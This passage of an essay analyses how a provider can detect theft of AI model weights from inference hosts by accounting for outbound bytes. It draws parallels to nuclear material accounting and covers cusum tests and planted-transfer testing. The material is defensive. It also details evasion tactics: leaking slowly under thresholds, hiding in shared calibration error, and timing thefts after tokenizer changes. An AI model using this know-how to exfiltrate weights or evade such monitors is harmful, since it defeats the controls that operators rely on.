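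The size of a 1 percent error in bytes depends on the message format. A host that puts each token in its own message sends 173 GB a day, so its error is 1.73 GB. A host that packs only token numbers into large messages sends about 2.6 GB a day, so its error is about 26 MB.

### One gigabyte from each of 1,000 hosts

Suppose a thief steals the whole model in one day by taking 1 GB from each host. On a host that normally sends 173 GB a day, the extra gigabyte is about 0.6 standard deviations of the random error. That error alone produces a surplus at least that large on more than one day in four, so someone looking at a single host would not notice the theft.

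The theft is easy to see in the fleet's total if the hosts' errors are independent. Some hosts send more than expected and others less, so these errors partly cancel. The error in the total grows with the square root of the number of hosts. For 1,000 hosts it is about 55 GB, and the stolen terabyte is about 18 times that.

More generally, a theft of S bytes stands out by

z = S / (σ√(ND))

standard deviations, where σ is the daily error on one host, N is the number of hosts and D is the number of days over which the operator adds up the surplus. If the thief takes 100 days instead of one, the total error rises to about 550 GB and z falls to 1.8. Honest traffic would produce a total that high about 3 percent of the time, which is weak grounds for shutting down a service.

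With the compact format, the standard deviation of the fleet's daily error is only about 0.8 GB. A thief who takes 100 days has to send 10 GB a day, which is 12 standard deviations.

Testing the hosts one by one would lose most of this advantage. If the operator accepts a 5 percent chance per day of a false alarm somewhere in the fleet, each host needs a threshold of about 3.9 standard deviations. The earlier example of a one-day theft from hosts that send 173 GB would then trigger an alarm on at least one host only about 38 percent of the time. The operator still needs to test each host as well as the fleet's total, because a theft from a single host is easier to detect on that host. Taking 10 GB a day from one machine adds almost 6 standard deviations there and less than 0.2 to the fleet's total.

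These figures assume that errors are normally distributed, but real traffic probably has more extreme days than a normal distribution would produce. Random variation is a poor explanation for a result of 12 standard deviations, but the cause could still be a misdirected backup rather than theft.

### Errors that every host shares

Errors don't cancel if they are the same on every host. A new tokenizer changes the average number of bytes per token across the fleet on the same day, as does a software update that adds a field to every message or a holiday that changes the mix of languages. If all 1,000 predictions are 1 percent too high, their total is also 1 percent too high, and adding more hosts wouldn't reduce that percentage.

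The table compares the two kinds of error for the theft of a one-terabyte model. Each figure is the size of the theft divided by the standard deviation of the fleet's total over the duration of the theft. The last column assumes that the shared error stays constant throughout.

| Normal traffic per host | Length of theft | Independent 1% errors | Shared 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 GB a day | 1 day | 18 | 0.6 |
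| 173 GB a day | 100 days | 1.8 | 0.006 |
| 2.6 GB a day | 1 day | 1,200 | 38 |
| 2.6 GB a day | 100 days | 120 | 0.4 |

With a shared error, only the fast theft from hosts using the compact format is still detectable. In the large format, 1 percent of the fleet's traffic is 1.73 TB a day, which is larger than the entire model.

Real errors are a mixture. If the random error on each host has a standard deviation of σᵣ and the shared error one of σₛ, the error in the total is

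√(NDσᵣ² + (NDσₛ)²)

The second term grows faster than the first, so it eventually becomes the larger of the two even if it starts out small. If the compact format has a random error of about 1 percent and a shared error of 0.1 percent, the 100-day theft amounts to 3.7 standard deviations on the first day, and adding up all 100 days raises that only to 3.8.

Collecting more data can't replace accurate calibration. Measuring the text and packets directly removes the main causes of shared error, and recalibrating after each software change limits how long any remaining error lasts.

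The operator could also keep some hosts as controls. Suppose a separate team rebuilds ten hosts from trusted software and gives them ordinary traffic. A tokenizer change affects these ten as much as the rest, so the operator can subtract their average surplus from every other host's. In the compact format, the random error in that average is about 8 GB a day when applied to the whole fleet. A theft of 10 GB a day is hard to distinguish from this error at first, but the error partly cancels over time. After 100 days, the total stolen is about 12 standard deviations of the accumulated error. The method fails if the attacker also controls the ten hosts, for instance through a tampered update that reaches every machine.

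### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear plants have dealt with the same problem for decades. A plant that processes plutonium or enriched uranium as powder or liquid can't count its material piece by piece. It has to measure what comes in, what goes out and what remains. The IAEA, the international agency that inspects civilian nuclear plants, defines "material unaccounted for", or MUF, as

MUF = (P_B + X − Y) − P_E

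P_B is the inventory at the start of the period, X is what the plant added, Y is what it removed, and P_E is the inventory at the end. Like R, MUF should be zero if nothing is missing, but in practice it is never exactly zero. For a plutonium reprocessing plant, which recovers plutonium from used reactor fuel, the IAEA expects a measurement error of 1 percent.

Inspectors aim to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites a 1990 calculation by the physicist Marvin Miller for Japan's large Rokkasho plant. With a 1 percent error and one inventory a year, inspectors there could reliably detect only a loss of 246 kg or more. The inspection agency calculated the smallest detectable loss as 3.29 times the relative error times the plant's throughput. The factor of 3.29 gives a 95 percent chance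 of detecting a real loss and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

The same factor applies to a fleet of inference hosts. With independent errors and 173 GB per host, the smallest theft the operator could reliably detect is about 180 GB in a single day, or 1.8 TB over 100 days, which is larger than the model. In the compact format, these limits are 2.7 GB and 27 GB.

Nuclear accountants distinguish a single large theft (abrupt diversion) from a series of small ones (protracted diversion). Camp's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* describes a protracted theft by Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer at the Russian research institute Luch. Over several months, Smirnov filled a 50-gram vial with highly enriched uranium 25 to 30 times while colleagues were out of the room, and collected about 1.5 kg. The institute wrote off up to 3 percent of its material as unavoidable loss. Smirnov took about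 1 percent, and the institute noticed nothing until police found uranium on him during an unrelated encounter.

According to PBS, Smirnov knew the accounting system well enough to keep each theft too small to show in the records. Luch's allowance for lost material helped him hide the thefts. Someone who knows a provider's tolerances could similarly send out stolen weights in amounts small enough to fit within the allowance for background traffic or retries.

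Avenhaus and Jaech's *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* examined whether smaller, more frequent balances would help detect losses at nuclear plants. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, it concluded that one balance for the whole period is the best test for a loss spread over that period, when the false alarm rate is fixed and the pattern of the theft is unknown. Monthly balances don't improve the chance of detecting a loss over three months, and dividing a plant into smaller areas doesn't help either. Later work found that this still holds when the measurements have systematic errors.

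The result applies only to protracted losses. More frequent balances do help detect abrupt losses, and smaller areas help locate a loss. This reasoning supports using five-minute and single-host checks to detect quick or concentrated thefts from an inference fleet, and the fleet's long-run total to detect slow, widespread ones.

A long-run total can also be hard to interpret. At a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. Lyman explains that powder had built up inside the equipment. The plant's instruments could measure this residue only to within about 15 percent, or 10 kg, so inspectors couldn't rule out the theft of 8 kg. The operator at first refused to cut the equipment open, but eventually spent $100 million cleaning and replacing it. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg.

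A provider can investigate an unexplained surplus with far fewer resources by recording everything that a few hosts send for a day and matching each byte to a known message. Ten hosts send 1.73 TB a day in the large format and 26 GB in the compact one.

### Adding up small surpluses

*Dynamic Materials Accounting Systems* (Smith, Stirpe and Shipley, 1980) works through a test that adds up small losses. The simulation removes 25 g from a plant in each of ten periods, or 250 g in all, which the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting. The ten material balances, in grams, are 47, 2, −109, 76, 2, 40, 62, −20, 34 and 18, which add up to 152 g. The standard deviation of the total is 100 g, so a threshold with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm is 165 g. The total falls below this threshold, so the test misses the theft.

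If an operator recalculates the total every day and compares it with the threshold, each check is another chance for a false alarm. Even if the threshold rises along with the total's standard deviation, the running total will eventually cross it without any theft. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed their text monitor to avoid this problem, and nuclear material accountants have used similar methods.

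One is the sequential probability ratio test, which has two thresholds. A total above the upper one indicates theft, a total below the lower one indicates that nothing is missing, and a total between them means that more data is needed. Smith and colleagues set the thresholds to detect a loss of 25 g per period, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 5 percent chance of missing a theft. After ten balances, the total was still between the thresholds. After twelve, it was 271 g, which correctly indicated theft. The true loss by then was 300 g.

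A weight thief could start on any day, so the operator also needs a test that can keep running for years. The usual choice is a one-sided cumulative-sum test, or cusum:

Q_t = max(0, Q_(t−1) + R_t/σ − k)

R_t is the fleet's surplus on day t, and σ is now the standard deviation of that daily surplus. Each day the test subtracts a small constant, k, which is unrelated to the allowance K. The alarm goes off when Q exceeds a limit, h.

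Suppose k is 0.25 and Q starts at zero. A surplus of 1.1 standard deviations on the first day raises Q to 0.85. On the second day, the surplus is −0.4, and Q falls to 0.20. On the third, it is −0.9, which would make Q negative, so Q resets to zero. Without the reset, the running total could fall far below zero over several quiet months, and a thief could then steal a great deal before the total looked unusual.

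The software company SAS publishes a table of the average time such tests take to raise an alarm. With k at 0.25 and h at 10, a cusum gives a false alarm about once every 2,072 days, or 5.7 years, when no weights are leaking. The next table combines the SAS alarm times with the example fleet's errors, assuming the errors are independent.

| Daily theft, in standard deviations | Average time to alarm | Time to steal 1 TB at 173 GB per host | Time to steal 1 TB at 2.6 GB per host |
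|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 125 days | 73 days | 13 years |
| 0.5 | 37 days | 37 days | 6.7 years |
| 1 | 14 days | 18 days | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 6 days | 9 days | 1.7 years |

In the large format, a thief who takes about five weeks finishes at about the average time of the alarm, and a slower thief usually finishes before the alarm. A thief who compressed the weights to 256 GB, as in the earlier example, would finish before the average alarm time at every rate in the table. In the compact format, the alarm comes on average more than a year before the theft is complete, or months before if the thief compresses the weights.

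A shared error would undo much of that protection. If every prediction in the compact format is 0.1 percent too high, the expected total includes 2.6 GB a day that the hosts don't send. A thief could send that much without raising the average surplus above zero, and would need a little over a year to steal the model, or about 100 days if they compressed it first. If the predictions are too low, the cusum gives a false alarm within days, but the operator won't notice predictions that are too high unless a second cusum checks for negative surpluses.

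Burr and Hamada (2014) apply a joint cusum test to a nuclear plant's series of values for material unaccounted for (MUF). For an inference fleet, the operator should at least combine a cusum with a simple limit on each day's surplus. With these settings, the cusum takes almost three days to detect a theft of 5 standard deviations a day, but a single-day limit of 4 standard deviations would usually catch it on the first day.

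### How many alarms are real

Weight theft is rare, so even a small false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose someone tries to steal the model once every ten years. If the operator checks each host daily with a threshold of three standard deviations, 1,000 honest hosts produce about 1.35 false alarms a day. Over ten years, that is nearly 5,000 false alarms for one real theft. The cusum on the fleet's total produces fewer than two false alarms over the same ten years, so if it detects the theft, each of its alarms has a better than one in three chance of being real.

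Running the same cusum on each host would produce a false alarm somewhere in the fleet about every two days. By a standard approximation, raising h from 10 to about 20 would reduce this to one false alarm a year across the whole fleet. It would also double the average time to detect a theft of one standard deviation a day, from 14 days to 28.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends partly on how much harm a missed theft would do. Lyman argues that nuclear inspectors should tolerate a higher rate than the 5 percent their advisers set in the 1970s, and points out that people have accepted much more sensitive airport security checks since the attacks of September 11, 2001. The argument applies to model weights too, since a provider can't take back a stolen model. But a higher rate helps only if staff keep investigating alarms after many have turned out to be false.

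The Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield, in England, shows how that can fail. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) reports that 83,000 liters of radioactive liquid leaked from a broken pipe into a sealed steel-lined room. The leak may have begun in July 2004, but the staff didn't find it until April 2005. Between July and March, the instrument that measured the liquid level in the room gave more than 100 spurious alarms, and operators investigated only two. An official inquiry later criticized "an alarm-tolerant culture", according to The Independent's *Damning report reveals series of safety lapses at Sellafield*.

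The plant's material accounts also showed signs of the leak. In the summer of 2004, a balance was slightly outside its normal range, but the staff weren't concerned. In March 2005, they put a large discrepancy down to a mistake in a complex calculation. They believed a loss that large was impossible in such a modern plant. Another calculation in April confirmed that 19 metric tons of uranium were missing. Lyman credits the accounts with the first sign of trouble that anyone pursued, since several of the safety instruments were faulty.

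With two alarm thresholds, an operator can get some of the benefit of a sensitive alarm without having staff respond to every alert. At the lower threshold, the system could automatically slow the suspected hosts' links to just above their expected traffic and start recording everything they send. Customers would barely notice, so a few false alarms a week would do little harm. At the higher threshold, the system would page an engineer, who would have to explain the surplus in writing before closing the alarm. If the engineer suspects a calculation error, the alarm should stay open until someone finds the error.

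After an alarm, the operator normally resets the cusum to zero. JMP's *One-Sided CUSUM Charts* describes restarting it from a "head start" above zero instead. With a head start, the next alarm comes sooner if the investigation missed a theft that is still going on.

### Three speeds of theft

An alarm is useful only if the operator can act on it before the theft is complete. Nuclear inspectors face a similar deadline. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the official definition of "conversion time", the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. For separated plutonium, the goal is to detect the loss of 8 kg within a month. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, so the deadline for weights is the time the thief needs to send the rest of the model.

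Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft. A fast theft finishes before anyone can intervene. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, which gives a response team time to detect and possibly stop it. A slow one takes months or years, and the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. They argue that any detection system forces the thief to choose between probably getting caught and leaking slowly enough to escape notice.

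Without a limit on outbound traffic, the thief can avoid that choice. Stealing 1 GB from each of 1,000 hosts would raise the day's total by 18 standard deviations, but on 10-gigabit links the theft could be over in about a second. The next table compares theft and detection times when a cap limits each host to twice its normal average rate, assuming independent errors and the cusum described above.

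| Theft of 1 TB | 173 GB per host | 2.6 GB per host |
|---|---|---|
| Fast: all the spare capacity under the cap | Complete in 8 minutes, after one or two five-minute readings | Complete in 9 hours, visible in the first reading after about 9 GB |
| Intermediate: 100 GB a day for 10 days | Alarm after about 7 days, on average | Alarm on the first day |
| Slow: 10 GB a day for 100 days | Average alarm comes after the theft is complete | Alarm on the first day |

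The compact format makes the surplus easier to see and allows a lower cap, which lengthens the fastest theft from eight minutes to most of a working day. In the large format, only an automatic response could stop the fast theft. For the intermediate-speed theft, the response team would have about three days after the alarm, on average, but 700 GB would already be gone.

A provider might want to catch any theft that would finish within two years, since the stolen model would probably have lost much of its value after that, according to the earlier essay on compression. Over two years, a one-terabyte theft averages 1.4 GB a day across the fleet. In the compact format, that is about 1.7 standard deviations of random error, and a cusum would detect it in about eight days. But it is only 0.05 percent of the fleet's traffic, so a shared error of that size would hide it. If the thief compresses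 the weights to 256 GB, the figure falls to about 0.013 percent. A provider might achieve that accuracy by measuring the text, rebuilding each message and counting every packet, but not by estimating text size from an average.

### Planted transfers

The operator can test these calculations by having a tester send random data from working hosts and checking whether the alarm goes off. Earlier tests with single large files show whether the counters work. To test whether the system detects a slow theft, the tester has to send small amounts from many hosts for weeks. For example, sending 10 MB per day from each of 1,000 hosts matches the rate of the 100-day theft.

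The tester should know the thresholds, as Smirnov did, and choose the times when detection is hardest. The days after a tokenizer change are one such time, because the operator may mistake a real surplus for a calibration problem and raise b to remove it. Another good test would start with a very small leak and increase it slowly, to see whether the stolen bytes gradually become part of the baseline through regular recalibration. Calibrating only on the control hosts would prevent this.

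A few successful tests are weak evidence that the comparison detects leaks reliably. If an operator detects 20 planted transfers out of 20, it can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it would detect more than 86 percent of such transfers. Showing that the detection rate is above 95 percent takes 59 successes in a row. Tests of slow thefts take a long time, so the operator could supplement them by adding artificial surpluses of outbound bytes to old traffic records. This would test the statistical method thousands of times, but not the network equipment or the staff.

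The people who respond to alarms shouldn't know which ones are tests. With one planted transfer a month, those who investigate a fleet-wide alarm would nearly always find that data really had left the hosts, which would prepare them better for a real theft than years of false alarms. The tests would also give the provider a record of how long each step takes, from the first byte sent to the disconnection of the host.

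Someone outside the response team should keep a sealed record of exactly how many bytes each planted transfer sent from each host. After the test, the operator subtracts those bytes from the surplus and from the cusum. Any remaining surplus needs its own investigation, because a thief who learned the test schedule could have sent data at the same time.
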